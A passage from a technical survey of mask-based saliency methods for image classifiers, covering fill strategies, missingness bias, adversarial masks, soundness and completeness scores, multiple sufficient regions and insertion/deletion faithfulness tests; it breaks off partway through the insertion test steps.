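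MC-RISE, a method by Hatakeyama and colleagues, also randomises the fill, giving each hidden cell a colour chosen at random from a fixed set. For each colour, it computes a separate map of how the output changes when a pixel is covered with that colour rather than left visible. For a stop sign, it produced five maps, and red around the edge of the sign had by far the strongest positive effect. All five maps would have been the same if the choice of colour made no difference to the classifier.

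## The case for realistic fill or a retrained classifier

Random replacement images stop a mask from depending on any one fill, but the composites still look strange. A classifier is trained on ordinary photographs, which include nothing like half a dog set into half a kitchen or a picture with grey holes, so its response to such images may reveal little about how it treats real ones. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that a classifier's behaviour on these inputs is ill-defined, so any explanation that relies on them is unsatisfactory. They therefore make the composites look like real photographs. Other researchers train the classifier on composites until it can handle them.

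### How much holes mislead a classifier

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which look a little like a picture full of black squares. The predicted label changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels had little to do with its content. Filling the patches with average or random colours caused similar problems, while blurring them caused fewer.

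Optimised masks are also affected. Jain and colleagues ran Fong and Vedaldi's removal method on the ResNet-50 with black patches as the fill, then blacked out the patches that each mask ranked highest. The label changed no faster than when they blacked out random patches. But the test also used black fill, so it might not have detected a good mask.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found the same drift in LIME, a method that greys out random groups of regions and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. About 20.5% of 100,000 greyed pictures received one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. In one picture, greying out background regions lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003 even though the car was still there.

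Gupta and colleagues are less worried, and remark that image classifiers work fine on masked inputs in practice. The shape of the holes may explain much of the disagreement. Scattered squares add many straight edges, whereas a smooth mask over one region adds few, and Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches. The objective also matters, because a strange image can easily lower a label's probability, which is enough to satisfy the removal objective, but is less likely to preserve one particular label out of 1,000 by accident.

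### Painting in what plausibly belongs

Chang and colleagues fill the holes with a generative model, a network that has learned to complete pictures. They define the classifier's output on the visible pixels as an average over plausible completions:

p(a | visible) = average of f(visible + fill, a), with the fill drawn from G(fill | visible)

G is the generative model. The best one in their experiments was CA-GAN, an inpainting network that copies texture from the surroundings.

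An inpainter needs to know exactly which pixels are missing, and a mask value of 0.3 doesn't settle that. The method, called FIDO, therefore gives each pixel a probability of being kept. Each step of the search works as follows:

1. It draws a batch of on/off masks from these probabilities.
2. CA-GAN fills the holes in each one.
3. The classifier scores the results by the log-odds of the label, log(p/(1 − p)), and an L1 term penalises the size of the kept region.
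4. The search adjusts the probabilities, using a smooth approximation to the on/off draws much like the hard-concrete gates described earlier.

After 300 steps, which take about a minute, the probabilities form the saliency map. Using log-odds also changes the earlier argument about the whole image. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the usual loss by only 0.009 but raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. A smaller mask that removes a distraction can therefore raise the log-odds considerably even when the classifier is already confident.

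Chang and colleagues tested the fills themselves by removing random pixels from 1,000 pictures. Random removal should leave the object recognisable, so a good fill should restore the classifier's confidence. CA-GAN and another generative model did this much better than grey, blur or noise. FIDO also scored −0.021 on the saliency metric with CA-GAN, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 with the three simple fills (lower is better). That metric uses no fill, so CA-GAN had no built-in advantage.

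Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter to three methods and tested them on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. One method slides a grey patch across the picture, and another is LIME. The third, MP2, simplifies Fong and Vedaldi's removal method. It drops the L1 and TV penalties, starts with the whole picture and removes two mask cells at a time until the label's probability falls to chance.

| Method | Localisation error, usual fill (%) | With inpainting (%) | Deletion score, usual fill | With inpainting |
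|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9 | 38.95 | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05 | 26.55 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4 | 24.03 | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Lower scores are better throughout, so inpainting helped in every case, though it barely improved localisation for MP2. Simplifying the 2017 method had already cut its error from 29.35% to 24.4% without changing the blurred fill.

The sliding-patch test supports the objection more directly. When a 53 by 53 pixel patch lay outside the object's bounding box, filling it with grey changed the label's probability by 0.09 on average, while inpainting it changed the probability by 0.04. More than half of the apparent effect of covering the background with grey therefore seems to come from the grey itself.

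### When the fill restores the evidence

A plausible fill can restore what the mask removed. In Agarwal and Nguyen's freight car picture, a grey patch over part of the car lowered the label's probability from 0.832 to 0.391. When the inpainter filled the same patch, it completed the car, and the probability fell less. A saliency map made with the inpainter may therefore mark part of the car as unimportant because the inpainter can reconstruct it.

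The four-patch example, with evidence 4, 2, 1 and 0, shows how this can shrink a keep mask. Suppose the inpainter always repaints patch 2 correctly when patch 1 is visible, as it might repaint one side of a face from the other. At λ = 0.1, the best mask previously kept patches 1 and 2, for a total of 0.249. Keeping patch 1 alone now gives a probability of 0.953 and a total of 0.149, so the search drops patch 2. The classifier still relies on patch 2's evidence, but gets it from the inpainter.

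Whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. Under the conditional definition of removal, a pixel matters only if it adds something that the visible pixels don't already imply, so dropping patch 2 is correct. But it would mislead someone who wants to know which parts of the photograph the classifier used. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generative model limits their results and expect better models to improve them. Better models should produce more natural pictures, but also restore missing evidence more reliably.

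The keep objective adds a practical difficulty, because the inpainter has to invent a background from the object alone. Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on 50 bird pictures, using the same inpainter as FIDO, and found feathers and beaks pasted into the surroundings. They therefore use the removal objective, where the inpainter covers the object with background, much as it learned to do. They tested how well this removes the evidence by replacing the bird in 1,000 pictures and running another classifier, Inception-v3:

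| What replaced the bird | Pictures still labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original picture) | 92.3 |
| Blur | 26.4 |
| Grey | 13.3 |
| Inpainting | 8.9 |
| Noise | 4.4 |

Inpainting removed more evidence than blur or grey, but noise had the largest effect. Some of that effect may come from the bird-shaped patch of noise being unusual rather than from lost evidence, and this test can't separate the two.

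Chang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and used the keep objective, because their removal maps had more artefacts. This was probably because there are many ways to raise the probability of one of the other 999 classes. In Agarwal and Nguyen's comparison, MP2 with inpainting had a localisation error of 24.03% and FIDO 27.9%. The two methods also search in different ways, so the comparison doesn't settle which objective suits an inpainter better.

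The difficulty remains with newer generators. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-guided image generator, to repaint a picture's most important patches and see whether the label changes to the classifier's second choice. It repaints whole patches because the generator works poorly on isolated pixels, and it limits repainting to 10–50% of the picture. Above 50%, the generator often produces the second class by adding another object. A keep mask that covers 2% of a picture would leave 98% to repaint, so this kind of fill seems better suited to removing modest regions.

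### Do learned infillers improve masks?

Phang and colleagues compared fills in a single system, a masking network trained with both the keep and removal objectives. They used two learned infillers, CA-GAN and DFNet, and trained the network both for a fixed classifier and for classifiers that kept learning alongside it.

| Fill | Localisation error, fixed (%) | Localisation error, continually trained (%) | Average mask value, fixed (%) | Average mask value, continually trained (%) |
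|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pixels set to 0) | 36.1 | 33.2 | 37.8 | 46.4 |
| Blur | 36.2 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| CA-GAN | 39.4 | 33.6 | 42.4 | 46.7 |
| DFNet | 39.6 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 32.3 |

Leaving the holes unfilled worked best in both settings. With continual training, the classifier learns to cope with holes, so realistic fill matters less. The fixed classifier can't adapt this way, yet its masks also got worse with a learned infiller. DFNet, which was trained on irregular holes, did no better than CA-GAN, which may have done poorly because it was trained only on rectangular ones.

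Localisation error counts a mask as a success only if the box around it and the human-drawn box share more than half of their combined area. A mask that covers only a bird's head can therefore fail even if the head is enough for the classifier to recognise the bird. If the bird's box covers 30% of the picture and the head's box covers 5%, the overlap is at most 5/30, or 17%.

This probably explains some of DFNet's poor result. Its masks had the lowest average values in the table and the best saliency scores of the three fills, −0.03 with a fixed classifier against 0.08 for blur and 0.11 for CA-GAN. Chang and colleagues saw the same split among the six fills they tried with FIDO, where CA-GAN gave the worst localisation error, 57.0%, but the best saliency metric. In one of their pictures, the map for a fish included part of the net around it, which helps the classifier but lies outside the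 fish's outline. The comparison is therefore good evidence that learned fill doesn't help a mask find whole objects, but weak evidence about whether the mask reflects what the classifier uses.

### Training the classifier on masked pictures

The second remedy changes the classifier. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches blacked out at random. Its labels then changed much less when patches were missing, and its LIME explanations now did better than random ones.

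Żołna and colleagues use holes made by a masking network instead. They want masks that suit any classifier, not just one. They illustrate the difference with pictures made of two identical copies of an image side by side. One classifier could use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A mask made for either classifier would cover only one half, although both halves contain the evidence.

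Their training repeats four steps:

1. The classifier takes one small training step on whole pictures and on pictures from which the current masks have removed the marked regions.
2. The new version of the classifier joins a pool of earlier versions.
3. The program picks a classifier from the pool, choosing the newest half the time.
4. The masking network takes a step towards masks that make this classifier as uncertain as possible about the remainder, with an L1 penalty on size.

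A mask that exploits a quirk of the classifier soon stops working, because later versions of the classifier train on pictures that contain the same quirk. The localisation error was 53.5% when training against a fixed classifier, 36.5% against only the newest version of a retrained one, and 36.1% against a pool that included older versions. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from retraining the classifier.

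Żołna and colleagues then used realistic fill to check whether the masks had removed the evidence. Most of the 37 other networks they tried failed on pictures from which the fixed-classifier masks had removed the marked region. Accuracy rose sharply when a simple inpainting program extended nearby colours into the holes, so the masks had left much of the evidence in place. Inpainting did not raise accuracy on pictures masked by the continually trained system.

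SANM, from Formby and colleagues, also lets the classifier learn alongside the masks. The accuracy cost varies widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 (%) | SANM, whole picture (%) | SANM, masked picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 69.76 | 68.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47 | 73.81 | 67.04 |
| Lung CT | 71.95 | 71.20 | 71.22 |
| Brain MRI | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 95.80 | 95.80 | 95.24 |

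Masked accuracy is 2.20 points below the ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet and 8.43 points below it on CIFAR-100. Joint training accounts for 0.46 and 1.66 of those points, and hiding part of the picture accounts for the rest. Formby and colleagues suggest that the drop shrinks with larger datasets and higher resolution, which fits the larger drop on CIFAR-100's tiny pictures. The small drop on ultrasound is less impressive than it looks, because those masks mostly removed black background.

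Users can still use the answer from the whole picture and check it against the answer from the masked one. If the two agree, the masked picture was enough for that label. If they disagree, Formby and colleagues recommend a closer look, because something outside the mask contributed to the whole-picture answer.

### Which model the mask describes

One objection to retraining is that the mask then explains a different model. A hospital that wants to know why its classifier flagged a scan learns little from how a retrained copy behaves. Jain and colleagues raise this objection to retraining in general, since a finding about the new network may not hold for the original. Phang and colleagues make a similar point about masks trained against a changing pool of classifiers. Such masks show what could be useful to any hypothetical classifier, but may be inadequate for explaining a specific one.

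Żołna and colleagues' own results support the reply. They trained a system on half of the ImageNet classes and ran it on all of them. The localisation error was 40.0% overall and 39.5% on 50 classes that neither the classifier nor the masking network had seen in training. The masks were locating objects, since they can't have been explaining the classifier's use of labels it had never learned. That is useful when a doctor wants to see every region that could bear on a diagnosis, but it doesn't show which regions the classifier used.

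The reply is weaker against SANM if people use the jointly trained classifier. The mask then applies to the model in use, whose accuracy on whole ImageNet pictures is only 0.46 points below an ordinary ResNet-18's. But SANM can't explain an existing classifier, and Formby and colleagues designed it for recognisable objects, not for classes that differ in texture or diffuse patterns.

### Vision transformers and missing patches

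Some networks can process an image with parts missing, without any fill or retraining. A vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its self-attention layers, which pass information between tokens, accept any number of them, so one can delete a patch by dropping its token before the first of these layers.

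Jain and colleagues found that when they dropped tokens from a small vision transformer's input, it mostly kept its label or switched to a related one, such as from "flatworm" to "sea slug". Retraining it with half the tokens missing barely changed its behaviour, so in this case one can study the original model instead of a retrained one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of transformers labelling pictures correctly with tokens discarded, while a ResNet-50 mislabels the same pictures with those regions masked.

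However, a token can only be either dropped or kept, and the usual mask search needs values between 0 and 1, so Jain and colleagues couldn't use token dropping with Fong and Vedaldi's method. Token dropping suits LIME and RISE better because they only need to switch regions on and off.

Transformers can also make errors when the removed patches stay in the picture as black squares. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across the paper's scans, the errors tended towards "healthy" even when the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, stayed visible.

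They propose a much cheaper remedy than retraining. If z is the classifier's list of class scores, their method, MCal, replaces it with

R(z) = W·z + b

and chooses W and b so that the corrected label on a blacked-out picture matches the original label on the whole one. The classifier itself doesn't change. With four classes, the correction has only 20 adjustable numbers, and the problem is convex, so the search can find the best values. On medical data, Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal rivalled retraining at reducing the bias. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial distortion of the outputs. But MCal also learns to reproduce "tumor" from scans in which the black patches hide the tumour, so some of the correction must come from how common each class is and not from visible evidence.

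A transformer's tolerance of missing patches may not extend to very small regions. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) studied transformers that explain a label as a sum of evidence from separate parts of the picture. Self-attention mixes the patches, so the features credited to one part also contain information from the rest. When the researchers processed each part in isolation, accuracy collapsed, and retraining the models this way recovered only some of it. Masks have the same problem if they hide tokens after attention has begun to mix them, because the remaining tokens already contain some of the information the mask is supposed to remove.

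## Whether a small mask proves what the model relied on

Size penalties, random replacement images and realistic fill all produce the same kind of evidence, a composite image that contains a few original pixels and still gets the classifier's original label. Gupta and colleagues argue that this doesn't show those pixels caused the label on the whole photograph, because the same search can often find a mask for a label that the classifier rejects. Other researchers answer that a region that is enough for the classifier is real evidence about the classifier, even when it looks like noise to a person.

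### Masks that act as adversarial patterns

In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, a faint mask stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. The mask created an adversarial pattern, a change that people can hardly see but that alters the classifier's output. The whole cat was still visible, so the mask did not show which part of the image the classifier relied on.

A linear classifier shows how small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose that 25,238 of the 50,176 pixels in an image each add 0.01 to the score for "cat" and the other 24,938 each subtract 0.01, for a total of 3. With black fill, a mask value of 0.98 removes 2% of a pixel's contribution. Dimming every pixel by 2% lowers the score by 0.06, but dimming only the pixels that favour "cat" lowers it by about 5, to −2, which changes the label. A gradient search finds this pattern easily because the gradient gives the direction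 in which to change each pixel.

Dabkowski and Gal expect a masking network, like random fill and smoother masks, to help avoid adversarial masks. In theory the network can still learn to produce them, but it has to do so in one pass for pictures it has never seen, which is harder than fitting a mask to a single picture.

### Masks for labels the classifier rejects

The tabby-cat mask destroys a label, but the greater worry with a keep mask is that its pattern creates one. Gupta and colleagues ran their own search, including its TV penalty, on two CIFAR-10 pictures, one of a ship and one of a bird. They searched for masks for the right label and for a wrong one. They scored each mask by the average probability of its target label as the mask's pixels appeared in order on a grey background.

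| Picture | Target label | Probability on the whole picture | Score of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Ship | At least 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Ship | Cat | At most 0.00001 | 0.18 |
| Bird | Bird | At least 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Bird | Frog | At most 0.00001 | 0.71 |

Someone who saw only the frog mask and its score could reasonably believe that the classifier had labelled the picture "frog".

The bird mask's success is weak evidence, since the procedure did nearly as well for a label to which the classifier gave almost no probability, though the mask could still be right. The ship mask is more convincing because the gap between 0.94 and 0.18 is much wider.

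The score for "frog" could have come from the shapes that the grey pixels made, or from real but weak evidence, such as a greenish patch, that the rest of the picture outweighed. In the second case, the mask correctly shows what in the picture favours "frog" and is misleading only if it is read as an explanation of the classifier's actual answer.

### Completeness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues take their remedy from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove any false one. Here the statement is "the classifier gives label a to image x", its degree of truth is the probability f(x, a), and the mask m is the proof. The strength of the proof is the score from the table above:

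g(x, a, m) = average over s of f(x with its top s pixels kept and the rest grey, a)

where s runs from 1 to the number of pixels. The completeness α and soundness β of the mask are then

α(x, a) = min( max(g, ε₁) / f(x, a), 1 )

β(x, a) = min( max(f(x, a), ε₂) / g, 1 )

The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ stop tiny probabilities from dominating the results. Ignoring these constants, g lies between α·f and f/β, so if the two scores α and β are both near 1, the strength of a method's masks tracks the classifier's probabilities. A method's worst-case score is the lowest value over all labels for each image, averaged over the images.

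Gupta and colleagues examine an ImageNet picture to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". They compare two versions of their method with the masking network of Phang and colleagues, setting ε₁ and ε₂ to 0.

| | Gupta and colleagues, TV weight 0.01 | Gupta and colleagues, TV weight 0.001 | Phang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score g for "desk" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
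| Completeness for "desk" | 0.97 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Soundness for "desk" | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Score g for "desktop computer" | 0.15 | 0.29 | About 0.08 |
| Completeness for "desktop computer" | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Soundness for "desktop computer" | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |

The version with the weaker TV penalty has the best completeness, with a worst value of 1. But its mask for "desktop computer" scores 0.29, more than twice the classifier's 0.13, so its soundness is 0.13/0.29, or about 0.44. The smoother version's completeness is 0.03 lower, but its soundness is 0.89.

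The choice of ε₂ greatly affects soundness when the classifier's probability is tiny. The frog mask's soundness is about 0.001 if ε₂ is 0.001, and 0.14 if ε₂ is 0.1. Gupta and colleagues used 0.001 on Imagenette and 0.1 in their other experiments, so the Imagenette soundness scores aren't comparable with the others.

### What smooth and coarse masks do

A TV penalty and a low-resolution mask both make it harder to build fine patterns. Weakening either one lowered soundness in Gupta and colleagues' Imagenette test, as noted earlier, but it also raised completeness slightly:

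| Mask | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 grid, TV weight 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 56 × 56 grid, TV weight 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Full resolution, TV weight 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Maps of random numbers had a soundness of 0.69, so the rougher masks were less sound than chance. A random map is fairly sound because it gives little evidence for any label. The rougher masks still scored better on the deletion test, the insertion test and Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric. Until then, the usual reason for smoothing a mask was that it looked better, but soundness gives a reason that doesn't depend on taste.

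Smoothing does more harm in an ImageNet experiment with a ResNet-18, where Gupta and colleagues removed both restrictions together. They scored only the two most probable labels for each picture.

| Mask | TV weight | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 0 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| 56 × 56 grid | 0 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Full resolution | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 56 × 56 grid | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

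Using the TV penalty and the coarse grid together lowered completeness by 0.26. Most of the gain in soundness came from the TV penalty, and adding the coarse grid raised soundness by only another 0.05.

Smoothing the masks with a TV penalty didn't solve the problem on CIFAR-10. With ε₂ at 0.1, soundness can't fall below 0.1, because g is an average probability and never exceeds 1. Without the penalty, worst-case soundness was at that minimum, so for almost every picture the search found a mask that gave some wrong label an average probability near 1. A TV weight of 0.1 raised soundness to only 0.19 and lowered completeness from 0.99 to 0.80.

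### A theorem about intervals

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a smoothness limit helps in a simple case. Take a classifier that multiplies each of d inputs xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and returns the sign of the total as its label. Both lists of numbers have length 1, and no entry is larger than 10/√d. If y is the right label, +1 or −1, the products favour it by at least a margin γ:

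y·Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ γ > 0

A mask keeps a set S of inputs and sets the others to 0. It justifies label a if a·Σ wᵢxᵢ, summed over S, is positive. If S can be any set, a mask can always justify the wrong label by keeping only inputs whose products wᵢxᵢ have the same sign as that label.

Now suppose S has to be an interval, an unbroken run of L neighbouring inputs. This is the same as limiting the mask's TV to 2, because its values can step up once and down once. After a random shuffle of the inputs, the following holds for any small δ:

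- **Completeness:** if L is at least of the order of (1/γ²)·log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ some interval of length L justifies the right label.
- **Soundness:** if L is at least of the order of (1/γ²)·log(d/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ no interval of length L justifies the wrong label.

The proof relies on the shuffle, which makes the products in an interval a random sample of all the products. Their average is therefore probably close to the overall average, which favours the right label. The chance that a sample of L products favours the wrong label is at most e^(−cγ²L), where c is a constant. There are fewer than d² intervals, so the chance that any of them favours the wrong label is at most d²·e^(−cγ²L), which is less than δ when L is large enough.

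For example, suppose 6,000 of 10,000 inputs favour the right label and 4,000 favour the wrong one, all equally strongly. If any 900 inputs can be chosen, all of them can favour the wrong label. If the inputs are shuffled and the choice must be an interval, an interval of 900 has a negligible chance of containing more inputs that favour the wrong label than the right one. But an interval of 100 has about a 2% chance, and there are 9,901 such intervals, so probably well over a hundred of them favour the wrong label overall.

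The guarantee therefore applies only to masks above a certain size. A size penalty favors smaller masks, and a mask that is too small can be unsound even if it is a single connected piece.

The theorem also depends on the inputs being shuffled. If the 4,000 contrary inputs were side by side, a long interval could contain only those inputs. Evidence for a wrong label can be grouped this way in a photograph, because neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same thing. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as a simple illustration and suggest that the best restriction on masks depends on the task.

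### Returning one mask for every label

Phang and colleagues' masks matched the best soundness score on Imagenette, 0.84, simply because their masking network doesn't receive a label. It returns the same mask whichever label is being tested, so for a photograph with both elephants and zebras, the mask for either animal covers both.

A mask made for the top label mostly shows evidence for that label, so the probabilities of the other labels stay low and soundness is high. Completeness barely drops either, because with ε₁ at 0.01, any label with a probability below 0.01 counts as fully justified, and a confident classifier gives only one label a higher probability.

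Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating", though they say it can be unintentional. When they made their own method return one mask for all labels, its soundness rose sharply with no loss of completeness. To detect this, they calculate worst-case completeness over every label except the predicted one, using images where the second most probable label has a probability of at least 0.01. Both one-mask methods scored poorly on this measure.

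### What soundness penalises

A mask can also have low soundness even when it finds an object that is in the picture. The probabilities of all labels add up to 1, so a high probability for one label keeps the others low. Suppose a classifier gives "elephant" 0.98 and "zebra" 0.01 on a picture that contains both. Hiding the elephants may raise the probability of "zebra" a lot. If the zebra mask scores 0.5, its soundness is only 0.02. Gupta and colleagues present separate elephant and zebra masks as a practical benefit of their method, and leave soundness for pictures with several valid labels as an open question.

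The score also depends on what the search optimises. Gupta and colleagues maximise the probability of whichever label they are testing, so their search looks for a mask that makes "frog" as probable as possible. In SEAMS, Trędowicz and colleagues minimise the difference between the model's outputs on the composite and on the original picture. If the original probability of "frog" was 0.00001, an almost empty mask already matches it, and the search gains nothing by making "frog" more probable. Such a method should score well on soundness almost automatically, but its mask for "bird" could still reach the right probability through an adversarial pattern, and a high soundness score wouldn't rule that out.

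*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) derives a guarantee from a similar pair of conditions. One program, Merlin, selects features of an image, and another, Arthur, classifies the image from those features alone. If Arthur usually reaches the right class from Merlin's features, and selected features seldom lead Arthur to the wrong class, then there is an upper bound on how often images with the selected features belong to another class. The bound also depends on how unequal the classes are in size and how the features are correlated. It concerns what the features indicate about the data, so it doesn't directly show what an existing classifier used.

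Soundness and completeness don't have fixed meanings in this field. Rezaei (2023) uses them for two aspects of faithfulness, in response to shortcomings in tests that perturb the highlighted features. In some gradient-based methods, a map is complete if its scores add up to the classifier's raw score for the label. Gupta and colleagues recommend their own versions of the two as a sanity check and warn against treating it as proof that a method is safe for high-risk uses.

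### Patterns that look like artefacts

Smoothing removes patterns that look wrong to people, but a classifier may really depend on such patterns. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a label's probability above a threshold. They repeatedly removed the pixels whose loss mattered least, with no smoothness penalty. On CIFAR-10 the best 5% of the pixels looked like scattered dots, and four people could name the object in only 19.2% of cases. Networks did far better (accuracy in %):

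| Network | Whole pictures | Best 5% of pixels | Retrained on best 5% | Retrained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 92.60 | 53.66 |

The most important result here is that a new network trained only on the dots could label dots from new pictures almost as well as an ordinary network labels whole pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the dots are real statistical signals in the dataset. They warn that explanations shaped to suit human expectations may lead users to believe a model works as intended when it doesn't. On ImageNet, the pixels that were enough for the label "pizza" lay mostly on the plate and the table, and some of those for "giant panda" showed bamboo.

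The retraining experiment shows that the dots contain a usable signal, but not whether that signal lies in their colours or their positions. The original network chose the pixels in both training and test pictures after processing the whole picture, and the selection favoured the label it had predicted. The positions of the dots may therefore encode that prediction, and a new network could learn to use them without the colours. Gupta and colleagues raise the same concern about grey pixels.

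The dots also worked poorly on other networks trained on whole pictures. One ResNet18 labelled its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 labelled them with only 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that many different patterns can support the same label and that each network learns its own. But an adversarial pattern fitted to one network would give a similar result.

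SEAMS masks transfer better between networks. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by interpolation. Masks made for the network ViT-S/16 preserved an average class probability of 58.8% on that network and 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is evidence that they don't depend on a pattern that works on only one network. Their margin over randomly scattered pixels is modest, though. Those scored 43.9% on ConvNeXt-Tiny because interpolating between them recovers much of the picture.

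A very small sufficient region can also be a warning sign. In Carter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the sufficient sets were consistently smaller for pictures the network got wrong than for those it got right, even though it was less confident about the wrong ones.

Favoring smooth masks also causes a problem when the evidence isn't compact. A TV penalty based on absolute differences is proportional to the length of a region's outline. A 14 by 14 square has an area of 196 pixels and an outline of 56. A blood vessel 2 pixels wide and 100 long has nearly the same area but an outline of 204, so the penalty for keeping it is over three times as high. A coarse grid adds to the problem, because a cell 4 pixels wide can't isolate a vessel 2 pixels wide. SEAMS has no TV penalty, and on photographs of premature babies' retinas its masks followed the course and width of the vessels.

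### Several sufficient regions

Even a mask with no adversarial pattern may show only one of several regions that can each produce the same answer. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which three different regions are each sufficient for the network VGG to confidently answer "goldfinch". None of these regions is necessary, since the other two can support the label without it.

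To count such regions, they divided each picture into 49 patches and searched for the smallest combinations that kept at least 90% of the original probability. Their beam search starts from promising patches, adds one patch at a time and keeps only the best few combinations at each step. The large patches also make adversarial patterns harder to form, and *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) uses the same grid for that reason.

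About 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures had a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, about a fifth of the picture. How many had more than one such region depends on how much overlap is allowed. With their widest search, Shitole and colleagues found only one region in 79% of pictures when regions could share no patches, and in 59% when they could share one. They also report averages of about 2 and 5 regions per picture, which are hard to reconcile with those percentages. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) later reported more than one region in about 30% of 5,000 pictures when regions could share a patch.

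For a substantial minority of pictures, a single mask gives an incomplete account of what the network relied on. Shitole and colleagues give users a graph that shows several regions, each sufficient for the network's prediction, and how the probability falls as patches are removed from each. In a study with 100 participants, people judged which of two partly covered pictures the network would score higher. Those who saw these graphs did better than those who saw ordinary saliency maps. Some mask methods can also recover several regions. Suhail and colleagues, for example, obtained a separate mask for each of several otters in a picture.

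### Sufficient with what around it

Whether a region is sufficient also depends on what surrounds it. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes three versions of the claim, from which a network can learn to pick out its own sufficient inputs:

| Version | What the hidden inputs may be |
|---|---|
| Baseline | One fixed set of values |
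| Probabilistic | Random values from a chosen distribution |
| Robust | Any values within a set distance of the original ones |

For the robust version, training searches for the values most likely to change the answer, much as an attacker would. Masks found with grey fill support only a baseline claim, and those found with random photographs support a probabilistic one. Trędowicz and colleagues limit their claim to the fill used in the search and advise against reading their masks as maps of how important each pixel is.

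A region that is enough to produce a label on its own can stop being enough as more of the photograph appears. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example. A ResNet50 labelled a whole photograph "ladybug", and gave the same label when only a small set of its pixels was visible. Revealing at most 20 more of the original pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt. A region's effect in isolation is therefore an uncertain guide to its effect in the whole picture.

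Kelly and Chockler propose a stricter standard that requires the kept pixels to preserve the label and their removal to change it. For the ladybug, removing such a set changed the label to "leaf beetle". In a photograph of a washbasin, a tiny region was enough to keep the label, but with a probability of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. A region that was both sufficient and necessary gave the label a probability of 0.757. Matching the original 0.6 exactly took 82% of the picture, because some of the pixels outside that region lowered the probability. The size of an explanation therefore depends heavily on whether it must preserve the label or the probability. The necessity test still needs a fill for the removed pixels, and Kelly and Chockler find no natural way to extend it to many fills at once.

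In SANM, Formby and colleagues avoid part of the problem by letting the classifier answer from the masked picture itself, so the kept pixels and the shape they form are sufficient for that answer by construction. They still don't regard the mask as a full account of the decision. On lung and brain scans, the mask left out some regions that other methods highlighted, and they couldn't tell whether those regions held useful evidence.

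## Measuring faithfulness by adding and removing pixels

One composite shows how a classifier responds to one set of visible pixels. Revealing a few more pixels can change the answer, as it did with the ladybug photograph, so most tests of faithfulness use a series of composites. They add or remove pixels in the order a saliency map ranks them and record the classifier's probability at each step.

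### Insertion and deletion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two best-known tests as an alternative to comparing maps with boxes drawn by people. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a faithful map marks the road too, but scores lower in the box comparison because the road is outside the car's box.

The insertion test has four steps:

1. Sort the pixels by their score in the map, highest first.
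2. Start from a canvas with none of the original pixels and record the label's probability.
3. Reveal the pixels in order, a group at a time, recording the probability after each group.
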